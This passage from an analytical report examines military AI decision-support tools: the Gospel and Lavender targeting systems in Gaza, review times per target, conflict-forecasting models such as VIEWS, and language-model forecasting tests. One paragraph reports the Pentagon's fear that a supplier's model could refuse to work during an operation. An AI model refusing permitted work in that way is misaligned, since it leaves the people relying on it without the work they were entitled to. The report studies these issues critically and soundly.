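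The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on testing and record-keeping for high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A forecasting tool that a foreign ministry also uses to plan aid may not be exempt, but the heaviest duties apply only if that use is on the Act's high-risk list.

Independent checking has become weaker in the United States. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would reduce the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems independently of the services that buy them. Hegseth called the cut functions redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. Testing continued because the services carry out most of it themselves, but fewer outsiders can now challenge the results. The Pentagon also cut staff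 who work on protecting civilians.

Suppliers may want limits of their own. In 2026, Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk because of its restrictions on Claude. The Pentagon fears that a model could refuse to work during an operation and that people could die as a result. Anthropic argues that the blacklisting was illegal and violated its constitutional rights. Two courts have ruled so far, under different statutes. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". On 25 September, a Washington appeals court upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)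 explains that the dissenting judge thought the second statute required hostile intent, but the majority did not. The majority also found that the Pentagon had reacted to a refused contract term, not to the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely.

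### Fielding before testing

The practical objection to tested limits is that armed forces won't wait for the tests. The 18th Airborne Corps's first trial of Maven, in 2020, did not go especially well, but by early 2026 all the US combatant commands, which direct operations around the world, had licences for it. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) expects militaries to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, over the next few years. Testers would then have to examine what the software does as well as what it recommends.

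Even CSET's advice has moved towards earlier use. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recommends deploying new decision-support tools to command centres during real operations so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. Probasco was also the lead author of the two earlier works. The new advice is not a plain reversal, because it comes from a study of ammunition resupply and air sortie planning and includes evaluation teams at the commands. Real operations can serve as a test only if staff keep the old process running alongside the new tools and compare the results.

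Supporters of wide adoption can fairly answer demands for more testing by pointing out that few headquarters have measured their unaided analysts by terrain and season either. If tired analysts find 40% of launchers, a detector that finds 60% is an improvement even though it misses many. The sensible response is to give both the same test, which would also show whether they miss the same launchers. If they do, using them together gains little.

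Military exercises test systems in conditions more realistic than a laboratory's but less realistic than war. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how allied forces used ConductorOS, a tool that combines sensor data, in live-fire and amphibious operations during Exercise Talisman Sabre 2025. Such trials can reveal failed connections and confusing screens. They reproduce less well an enemy who is hiding to stay alive, or roads full of fleeing civilians.

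A harder objection is that war rarely resembles the test. The 2025 report cites research that found few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. It also describes how models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. The start of a war is at least as sharp a change. A system that has learned normal traffic near a border may become unreliable just when commanders most want its help.

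For reconnaissance, staff can partly answer this by checking the system while they use it. Suppose half of a detector's alerts have usually been right, and analysts check a random 100 each day. If only 30 are right one day, the chance of a result that poor without a real change in accuracy is below one in ten thousand, and the commander can restrict the system that same day. Users of warning models rarely get feedback this quickly. If a model puts the risk of an attack this month at 10% and no attack comes, the forecast may have been excellent or badly wrong, and users may need years of similar forecasts to find out.

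## The case against letting AI set the pace of decisions

Some critics oppose letting software set the pace of decisions, even if it passes its tests. Tests can show how often a detector is right, but they can't determine how long an officer should spend on each detection or who should count as a threat, which are the questions these critics care about most.

Critics argue that a person who approves many machine proposals under time pressure is not really deciding, and that a score hides debatable choices about what counts as a threat. Another argument, which applies mainly to crisis detection, is that a forecast can change events, for example by stigmatising a country or justifying a deployment.

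The critics disagree about the remedy. According to a commentary from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doesn't oppose new military technology as such and thinks its effects depend on how forces use it. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in a guest post on the ICRC's blog titled *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, opposes relying on AI to select targets at all, because she regards its flaws as permanent. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend training users to question the software, along with international rules or standards. They also warn that the word "support" implies a benefit, although such systems can weaken a user's judgment.

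### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Critics mainly cite Israel's war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Journalists have described three linked systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings, tunnels and other physical targets. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a chosen location, often the family home.

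Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel generated 100 a day, according to a *Washington Post* investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite official figures of 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. The military credited the Gospel with reducing civilian casualties, but critics in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called the system unproven at best.

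The best-known claims about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published in April 2024. Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the report. Staff checked samples of the list for the first two weeks of the war, then stopped after a check found Lavender right about 90% of the time. From then on, they treated the list much like an order. One source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

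If 37,000 people were on the list and the 90% figure held throughout, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them. This is a rough estimate, because precision usually falls when officers lower the threshold to get more names.

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects the account, saying that Lavender is only an intelligence database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The military's rules require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer to approve the target, and a commander to decide on the strike after weighing the expected civilian harm. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* also defends the process, arguing that the military uses AI only in early intelligence work, which analysts and lawyers check later.

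Abraham's sources described people who approved targets with too little thought, but much of the military's denial addresses a different claim, that software selects targets autonomously. The military may have had the rules it describes while some officers ignored or relaxed them.

A later investigation carried by the NZ Herald found that vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not the rule for every target. But it also supported part of the first account. The military had cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender result from two pieces to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite this investigation when they call the account of vetting in seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use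 reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. That view puts more of the responsibility on commanders, but it doesn't show that the checks were adequate.

Outsiders can't resolve the rest of the dispute. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence (*Questions and Answers*, 2024). Noah Sylvia argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

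### Approving without deciding

The time spent on each review determines how many suggestions a staff can handle. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the Israeli target centre early in the war. Suppose each worked eight hours a day and they did nothing but check 37,000 names.

| Time per name | Total work | Time for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | about 40 minutes |
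| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | about 15 working days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | about 77 working days |

The real staff had other work, so these times are too short. Even so, commanders could have required an hour's work on each person and accepted fewer targets in the opening weeks, because the software did not force anyone to approve names at a glance.

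A quick review is sometimes enough. An analyst may need only five seconds to see that a detector has labelled a timber lorry as a launcher. Checking that a target is male takes little longer, but it can't show that Lavender has wrongly marked a civilian man. To correct that mistake, the analyst has to read the underlying intelligence and have a real chance to reject the name.

Rejection rates would therefore help settle the argument about Gaza. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, reviewers who catch most errors should reject nearly 10%. If they reject only 1%, they are letting through at least nine errors in ten.

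Adding more approvers may not help much. Suppose an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each catch half of the errors that reach them. If they check independently, one error in eight gets through. If the officer and the commander rely on the analyst's check, half get through. Israeli commanders also needed to know whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source to judge how hard to check it, but intelligence reports did not show this, according to former senior officials in the NZ Herald report.

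Linked systems can make an early mistake harder to notice. If Lavender marks the wrong man, an accurate phone tracker can still lead a strike to his home. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out that debate has focused on autonomous weapons and comparatively little on software used within the targeting process. Kahn and colleagues list them among the scholars who fear that operators will become passive recipients of the software's output. Human Rights Watch reports that the ICRC has similar concerns about over-reliance and tempo, because faster operations can leave too little time to examine the sources behind a plan.

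### The choices behind a score

A Lavender score depends on several choices that can't be seen in the number. In February 2023 an Israeli intelligence officer gave a presentation on a tool for "finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The developers used positive-unlabelled learning. They gave the model data on people labelled as known suspects and on a much larger unlabelled population, and it searched for people who resembled the suspects.

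The difficulty is that the unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered members. A common way to handle this is to estimate *c*, the share of all members whom the service has already labelled. If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, then for a person with given characteristics,

probability of being a member = probability of being labelled / *c*.

Suppose a model gives a person a 45% probability of being labelled as a member. If *c*, the share of members who are labelled, is 0.5, the person has a 90% chance of being a member. If *c* is 0.75, the chance is 60%. Developers can't observe *c* directly, and intelligence services probably know more about members who use phones carelessly, so the labelled members are unlikely to be a random sample. The Israeli developers may have used another method, but they would still have needed some assumption about the unlabelled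 people.

The choice of warning signs also matters. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could reportedly raise a person's score. Frequent moves might distinguish some militants from their neighbours in peacetime, but moving house was much weaker evidence of anyone's loyalties after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza.

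However accurate it is, a model that identifies members of armed groups depends on a definition of "member". The IDF says its procedures cover members of organised armed groups, such as Hamas's military wing, and people directly participating in hostilities. Human Rights Watch worries that the training data could reflect Israel's much broader use of "terrorist", which has included Palestinian human rights organisations, though it has no proof that this happened. A sample check of the kind staff reportedly made for Lavender could not rule it out, because checkers who use the developers' definition would mark any result that fits it as correct.

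Officers also choose the score above which someone becomes a target. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, so choosing this threshold in effect means deciding how much doubt is acceptable. RUSI's Sylvia considers this arguably the point where human involvement matters most.

Another tool in the *Post* investigation shows how a simple display can hide weak assumptions. To estimate occupancy in about 50 buildings, a unit used phone connections to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided that number by the district's normal population. The software showed a green light if occupancy was 25% or less. Suppose 40% of residents are still there, but half of them are children without phones or adults whose batteries have died. The estimate would be 20% and the light would be green, even though a building that normally houses 60 people would still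 contain about 24.

Better counting would fix that error, but a commander would still have to decide how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given military advantage. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) explains Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that current systems can't make this value judgment. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, fears that relying on computed numbers will displace this judgment and make civilian harm seem normal. People choose how many civilian deaths to accept per militant, and software could apply a low number or a high one. In 2014, the accepted ratio was one civilian for a senior militant, according to a former Israeli military legal adviser. Soldiers' testimonies put it at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the later war.

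### When a forecast changes events

In crisis detection, the decision may be a diplomatic visit or a troop deployment. Tshilidzi Marwala writes in United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* that "prediction is never neutral". A warning can redirect money, stigmatise a country or justify an intervention, so a flawed model can do political damage before any fighting starts. Marwala supports conflict forecasting but wants people to oversee and audit it.

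In the country with a postponed election and a dismissed general, a leaked ministry forecast of a 40% risk of conflict may lead investors to leave and the president to arrest the general's supporters. A neighbour may keep its troops near the border as a precaution. Each response could make conflict more likely, though a mediator who arrives because of the forecast could make it less likely.

Reactions to a model's forecasts also make the model harder to evaluate. If the model correctly gives a 40% chance of conflict without mediation, and mediation then halves the risk, conflict will follow only about 20 of every 100 such warnings. The model will look badly calibrated even though its forecasts were right. A forecast that provokes conflict will look more accurate than it was, because the conflict it caused counts as a correct prediction.

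More accurate forecasts may have a greater political effect. In *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, Marwala suggests that a model with 80% accuracy might guide preventive diplomacy, while one with 95% could influence military strategy and financial markets. The percentages are only illustrations, but it is reasonable to expect leaders to act more forcefully on forecasts they trust. A government with better forecasts than its rivals could also use them to exploit a coming conflict.

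In United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, Marwala proposes making forecasts easier to challenge. One method he recommends, rough set theory, sorts cases by explicit rules and keeps the uncertain ones separate. Suppose fighting followed all eight past crises in which a neighbour massed troops and closed its embassy, but only four of the ten in which it massed troops and kept the embassy open. A new crisis with massed troops and an open embassy would go in the uncertain group, and a diplomat could see why and ask whether the past cases are relevant.

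This would help officials find a bad assumption, but it wouldn't stop investors from reacting to a warning. Marwala shows that a forecast could plausibly harm a country, but he names no country where this has happened and doesn't show how often it does.

### The comparison with human intelligence

Supporters can reply that intelligence produced by people alone has many of the same faults. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected its output. The deadly drone strike in Kabul took place without Maven. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used fixed cut-offs for expected civilian deaths, a precedent RUSI's Sylvia calls controversial.

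This reply weakens the argument about hidden choices, because a headquarters can record a model's definitions and threshold for others to inspect, which is difficult with an analyst's hunch. But an analyst's bad assumption mostly affects that analyst's cases, while the same assumption in Lavender could affect scores throughout Gaza, where 2.3 million people lived.

The reply is less effective against the argument that officers make these decisions in name only. Officers have no doubt always signed papers they hadn't read properly. But when analysts found 50 targets a year, their superiors had about a week to review each one. At 100 a day, a new target arrives every 14 minutes. Unless the military adds reviewers or limits the number of suggestions, officers must spend less time on each.

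The claim that forecasts affect politics also applies to human warnings. An ambassador's leaked cable can frighten investors as much as a risk score can. AI makes it easy to produce frequent forecasts for every country, and a number may seem more neutral than the opinion of an ambassador with known views.

Greater accuracy would answer some of the objections. Fewer civilians would be wrongly marked as militants, systems would make fewer of the mistakes with Arabic slang that an internal Israeli audit found, and a hurried approval would be less likely to end in a wrongful death. But reviewers wouldn't have more time, and research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people check consistently accurate systems less carefully.

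A more accurate system can also make more mistakes if it suggests many more targets. If analysts working alone identify 50 targets a year and are wrong about 10% of them, they make five mistakes. A system that suggests 100 targets a day and is wrong about 1% would make 365 mistakes a year. Supporters argue that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and saves lives, so the other 36,135 suggestions might justify the system. To accept that argument, a commander would need evidence that the additional strikes shorten the war, and would still have to judge how many wrongful deaths a shorter war was worth.

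## Can models forecast where conflict will break out?

Statistical models can forecast fairly well where people will die in fighting over the next year, mostly because fighting tends to continue in the same places. They are much worse at predicting whether fighting will break out in a peaceful place, or in which month. This weakness matters to foreign ministries because they already know about the wars in progress and most want warning of new ones.

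### From news reports to a forecast

The main public example is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes its data and units. Such a forecast takes five steps.

1. Coders record past violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) works mostly from news reports and logs each deadly event with a date, a place and a best estimate of the deaths.
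2. Researchers choose what to forecast. VIEWS forecasts deaths in a single month, either for a whole country or for one square of a map grid. Near the equator a square measures about 55 by 55 kilometres, and the grid for Africa and the Middle East has 13,110 of them.
3. They attach inputs to every square and month, such as past deaths there, population, natural resources, climate and some economic data.
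4. They train a model by pairing the inputs from one month with the deaths in a later month. For a forecast 14 months ahead, the inputs for January 2015 go with the deaths in March 2016, and so on for every square and month since 1990.
5. They give the trained model the latest inputs, and it produces estimates for the coming months.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, built at the Center for Crisis Early Warning in Munich. One part estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given square and month. The other, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die if anyone does. The model outputs a list of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of any deaths is 8%, about 920 are zeros and the other 80 are spread over the plausible tolls.

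A forecast that gives probabilities for different death tolls is more useful than one that gives only the average. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but a government would prepare for them differently.

The data also arrive late. Forecasts for July 2024 onwards used data only up to April, so they could not reflect a crisis that began in May.

### News text, ACLED and the military users

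Most inputs in VIEWS change slowly. A country's terrain is the same every month, and its infant mortality barely changes in a year, so neither helps much in predicting when fighting will start. News coverage changes from week to week. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) therefore used the text of more than four million newspaper articles. A topic model grouped words that tend to occur together into topics. They then fed each topic's share of the news about a country into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees trained on different samples of the data. If articles about a country shift from trade towards the army and the courts, the estimated risk can rise before anyone is killed.

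Mueller and Rauh later turned the method into a forecasting service, ConflictForecast, which shows users the topics that raised or lowered each estimate. ACLED, the conflict data organisation, publishes forecasts through its Conflict Alert System (CAST). *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a similar CAST feature, "What's driving the forecasts?", which lists the main variables behind each forecast. These explanations help an analyst judge a forecast, but they don't make it more accurate.

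In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) to help US combatant commands anticipate instability. Its software turned news stories into event data, which are coded records of who did what to whom. Models used these data to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic or religious violence, and domestic and international crises, at first in the Asia-Pacific region. Researchers now know ICEWS mainly for its event data, which became public in 2015.

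Germany has the clearest current military user. The Center for Crisis Early Warning describes itself in *Kompetenzzentrum Krisenfrüherkennung* (2022) as an important part of the early-warning system of the armed forces and the defence ministry. Its head, Carlo Masala, says in the center's *Only a sound data basis provides good forecasts* (2022) that the aim is to provide "early indications of crisis-like developments", not to predict wars.

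Canada is at an earlier stage, with research still under way. The Department of National Defence's *Fast forward* invites outside teams to forecast conflict deaths from VIEWS data, with a first prize of $150,000. Every forecast must include a machine-generated explanation, because the department hopes eventually to give such models to its intelligence analysts. One team's grant runs until May 2027.

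VIEWS has mostly civilian partners. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the UN's commission for Western Asia paid to extend the system to the Middle East and publishes the forecasts on a dashboard. The German Foreign Office funded the latest VIEWS competition, and a member of its PREVIEW team sat on the scoring committee. CAST and ConflictForecast have no well-documented military users.

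### Why outbreaks are harder than continuing wars

A model that uses only the locations of recent conflict deaths can forecast well, because wars tend to last for many months and to start again after they stop. Past violence is also a proxy for things that nobody has measured, such as how many armed men live in a district and whom they hate. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) shows how much of the VIEWS model's performance comes from data on past violence.

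| Inputs | Area under the curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.632 | 0.049 |
| Basic model and conflict history | 0.892 | 0.225 |
| The same, with social and natural geography | 0.923 | 0.227 |
| Full VIEWS ensemble | 0.948 | 0.277 |

Average precision is roughly a model's precision averaged over all possible alert thresholds. Adding conflict history more than quadruples it, while adding geography barely raises it. The study's own model, which uses only patterns of past conflict, scored within 0.007 of the full ensemble.

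A model can get scores like these even if it never forecasts the start of a war. In a hypothetical group of 200 countries, 30 were at war last month. This month 28 of those are still at war, two are at peace, and one of the other 170 has gone to war. A rule that predicts no change from last month raises 30 alerts, 28 of them correct, so its precision is 93%. It finds 28 of the 29 countries now at war, so its recall is 97%. But it misses the only new war, and it would miss any new war in later months too.

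Mueller and Rauh call forecasting the start of conflict in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem". It is hard partly because outbreaks are so rare that most alerts are false even when a model is good. Models also have few outbreaks to learn from, and these have different causes. Countries with the same poverty, repression and ethnic divisions often have quite different futures, so the known risk factors can show which countries are at risk but not which one will go to war.

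The Munich model has the same weakness. For a square in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the possible death tolls it gave for 2018 were zero, but a significant number of people died there. The model also tends to mark clusters of squares around existing fighting as risky, but violence then occurs in only some of them. Mittermaier and colleagues say their models are better at predicting where deaths will occur than when.

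### The VIEWS competitions

VIEWS has run two competitions in which research teams forecast the same thing from the same data. In the first, teams predicted how the number of deaths would change. According to Hegre and colleagues, most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, and even the sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places.

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts to the 2023/24 competition. Each set gave a full spread of possible death tolls for each month in each country or grid square, counting only deaths in conflicts that involve a state. Each team made forecasts for 2018 to 2023, whose outcomes were already known, and for July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future when the forecasts were due in June 2024. The methods ranged from sampling past death tolls to using transformers, the type of neural network behind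 language models.

The main scoring rule rewards forecasts that put high probability on death tolls near the actual one. For every possible toll, the scorers take the forecast probability that deaths would be at or below it, then subtract 1 if they were and 0 if they weren't. They square these differences and add them up, so a lower score is better. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the size of the error.

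In an example from Hegre and colleagues, forecaster A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while forecaster B gives even odds of no deaths or 120. If nobody dies, A scores 1.01 and B scores 30, where lower is better. If 101 people die, A scores 81.81 and B still scores 30. Over one month of each kind, B wins with an average of 30 against 41.41. But peaceful months are far more common in the real data, and A would win unless 101 people died in more than about 36% of months. The scoring rule is fair, but when most months are peaceful, it does little to reward models for warning of violence.

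The organisers compared the entries with deliberately simple baselines. One, which forecasts zero deaths everywhere, scored an average of 56.84 at country level over 2018 to 2023 (lower is better). Another, Conflictology, uses a country's monthly death tolls from the past 12 months as the possible tolls for each month of the next year. It scored 49.36, which is 13% better.

Extending the last known month into the future did far worse, at 158.16, mostly because of a very poor score for 2023. The likely reason is Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray was extremely deadly in October 2022, the last month of data, but a ceasefire followed on 2 November. Using a year of history gave some protection against this error.

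The baselines are even harder to beat on the grid, where 99% of observations are zeros. The Munich team published its main model's scores for each of the six known years.

| Year | Munich model | Best simple baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9279 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1311 | 0.3% |
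| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 | 3.9% |

The model won every year, which is unlikely to be luck, but never by more than a tenth. Its margin nearly vanished in 2021 and 2022, when wars killed the most people. A few enormous death tolls dominate the average in such years, and no entrant could have predicted them closely. The yearly score mostly measures how violent the year was, since it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of deaths.

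Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the small margins understate the gain. They simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that when nearly every observation is zero, small differences in score can reflect sizable differences in accuracy. Their model clearly beat the baselines when they ranked the models only in countries and years with some violence. This is good evidence that the model improves on simple historical baselines in places with conflict, but it doesn't show that the model can predict where the next conflict will break out.

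The live year was a tougher test. In February 2025, more than halfway through the period, PRIO, the Oslo institute that helps run VIEWS, reported that Conflictology was ahead of all 13 teams at both country and grid level, even though anyone could run it in a spreadsheet. A model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, which estimates how countries move between states of conflict, was close behind in the country ranking.

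In the March 2026 version of their paper, Mittermaier and colleagues say their models finished first among all contributions at grid level. The baselines were not contributions, so we can't tell from this result whether the models overtook the Conflictology baseline.

A newer model may do better. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) claim in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* that their model is substantially more accurate than the official VIEWS forecasts one to twelve months ahead. They also compared it with several standard forecasting methods but not with Conflictology, which should be the first method to compare against after the 2025 ranking. Their model relies mainly on recent violence and its spread between neighbouring areas, and slow-moving social and economic data contributed little.

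### Forecasts from language models

The first published tests of language models for forecasting conflict are discouraging, though they used models from 2023 and 2024 that are far behind the best ones of 2026. Language models might be expected to detect signs of trouble that a table of past deaths leaves out, because they are trained on text about the politics of every country.

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models whether deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases. Nemkova scored the models by F1, which is twice the number of correct alerts divided by the sum of all alerts and real events. A perfect score is 1.

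| Forecaster | What it received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | Nothing | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | Eleven figures on recent fighting | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | The same, with three months of event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o | The same, with three months of event counts | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least English-language coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models classified countries as dangerous or safe and ignored what was happening in a particular month.

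That fits the results, but the comparison was not equal. The regression received deaths, volatility and recent trends, while the language models got a country's name and a date, and later a short series of event counts. A name and a date are too little information to forecast next month's deaths. Surprisingly, the event counts made both language models worse overall. Testing whether a language model can match the regression would require giving it the same eleven figures.

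Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave Llama much more evidence, including conflict statistics and the scores of other forecasting models. They tested 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, 21% of which escalated. Llama's first answers had an F1 of 0.278. They then had the model diagnose why it was uncertain and act on that diagnosis, for example by comparing sources that disagreed or giving more weight to recent reports. This raised F1 to 0.379, while simply asking the model to reflect raised it to 0.296.

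These numbers look less impressive when compared with always predicting escalation, a baseline the study leaves out of its main results. With 65 escalations in 310 cases, that strategy would have an F1 of 0.347. Llama's first answers scored below that, and the improved version scored only slightly above it. Recall rose from 39% to 68%, but the improved version also raised roughly 50 more alerts, and only about a quarter of its alerts were right.

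Giving a model documents to read has had mixed effects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), retrieved documents cut GPT-4's average error in forecasting monthly deaths from 218 to 94 for Israel but raised it from 326 to 363 for Somalia.

Good results from a language model would need careful checking, because its training data may include how a past crisis ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on a conflict that began after their training data ended. Forecasts sealed in advance, like those in the VIEWS live year, would also avoid it. Until newer models are compared with Conflictology in this kind of test, a ministry has little reason to prefer their probabilities to those of a simple regression.

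None of these tests separately measured how well models forecast the start of a conflict. Most of the countries were already at war, and the models had to predict whether the killing would get worse.

### Missing data and prevented wars

A zero in the UCDP data can mean that nobody died or that nobody reported the deaths. Fighters may cut the phone lines, and editors may not care about a remote district. Mittermaier and colleagues consider the details of recorded events reasonably accurate, but it is often impossible to say how much violence goes unrecorded. Researchers train a model on this incomplete record and then grade it against the same record, so correctly forecasting a massacre that no journalist reached would lower the model's score.

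News coverage of conflict varies widely by country. Nemkova counted 0.29 English-language news articles for each recorded conflict event in Myanmar and 63.9 in Israel. Forecasts based on news text therefore have far less data for Myanmar, and a change in coverage there may only mean that a foreign reporter has arrived.

The 2023/24 competition also left out some violence that aid agencies have to prepare for. It counted only deaths in conflicts involving a state, so a war between two militias or a militia's attack on a village would add nothing to the count.

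Successful prevention distorts the data used to train forecasting models. If mediators halve a 40% risk of war, the original forecast will look too high even though it was correct. A model retrained on the outcomes will then estimate a 20% risk for the same warning signs. If a ministry decides that 20% is too low to justify sending mediators, the risk returns to 40%.

To avoid this, ministries would have to record when and where they intervened and share that record with the modellers. Much of this information is secret. Officials also choose the most dangerous cases to work on, so even a complete record would not easily show what their work achieved. The problem is probably small today because few governments act on these forecasts, but it would grow if the forecasts became good enough to act on.

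### How a weak forecast can still help

Even a forecast that is usually wrong can justify a cheap response. Mueller and Rauh weigh the cost of unnecessary interventions against the damage from conflict, and they find that news-based forecasts of onset are useful even on that test. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance of war, *e* the chance that an intervention prevents a war that would otherwise happen, *D* the damage from a war and *C* the cost of intervening. Intervening pays when

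*p* × *e* × *D* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*eD*).

Suppose a mediation mission costs €2 million and prevents one in twenty of the wars that would otherwise break out, each of which would do €2 billion of damage. The mission is worth its cost if the risk of war is above 2%. An onset alert that is right only 7% of the time, like the one in the introduction's example, would easily justify it. But if mediation prevents only one war in 200, the risk has to exceed 20%, and the same alert is no longer enough. Governments know little about how often mediation works, so a better estimate of that rate, *e*, might improve their decisions more than a better forecasting model would.

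The ranking of cases matters more than their exact probabilities when deciding which ones analysts should study. In Nemkova's test, the regression raised alerts for 256 cases, or 39% of the total, and these included 78 of the 132 escalations, or 59%. Analysts who followed the alerts would have studied about 50% more escalations than analysts who chose the same number of cases at random. That gain is modest, and real analysts don't choose at random. A ministry could easily run a more useful comparison by asking its analysts to list the cases they would study before they see the model's list.

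Ministries should also rank peaceful countries separately. Countries at war will fill the top of a combined list, and analysts already follow them. A list limited to countries that have had no fighting for several years will have lower precision, but every correct entry will give the ministry new information.

Because the models predict where violence will happen better than when, they suit decisions that hold for a year or more. An aid agency can use them to decide where to store food, and a defence ministry to decide which languages its analysts should learn. They offer little help in deciding whether to evacuate an embassy this week, because a government needs evidence of what a particular army is doing now to make that decision.

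## Can AI warn that a particular attack is coming?

AI can help analysts notice an adversary's preparations sooner, but nobody has published a test showing that it can predict whether those preparations will lead to an attack. A warning officer wants to know whether a particular army will attack a particular target and roughly when, whereas VIEWS forecasts a country's risk of conflict over a month or a year.

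Models have very few past attacks to learn from. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that most collections of conflict data hold a few dozen cases, or a few hundred at best, far fewer than the tens of thousands they would like. An adversary may also hide a planned attack by pretending to be on exercise, or bluff about attacking to win concessions. And if its leader has not yet decided whether to attack, there is no decision to discover.

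The shortage of cases is less severe for frequent small attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention Raven Sentry, a tool that US forces used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Insurgents there attacked often enough to give a model many examples to learn from, whereas surprise invasions by states are rare.

### Learning what is normal

Most warning software looks for anomalies, which are departures from a normal pattern. For a barracks near a border, the process might take four steps.

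1. Satellites photograph the barracks repeatedly, and software lines up the images so that each pixel covers the same ground.
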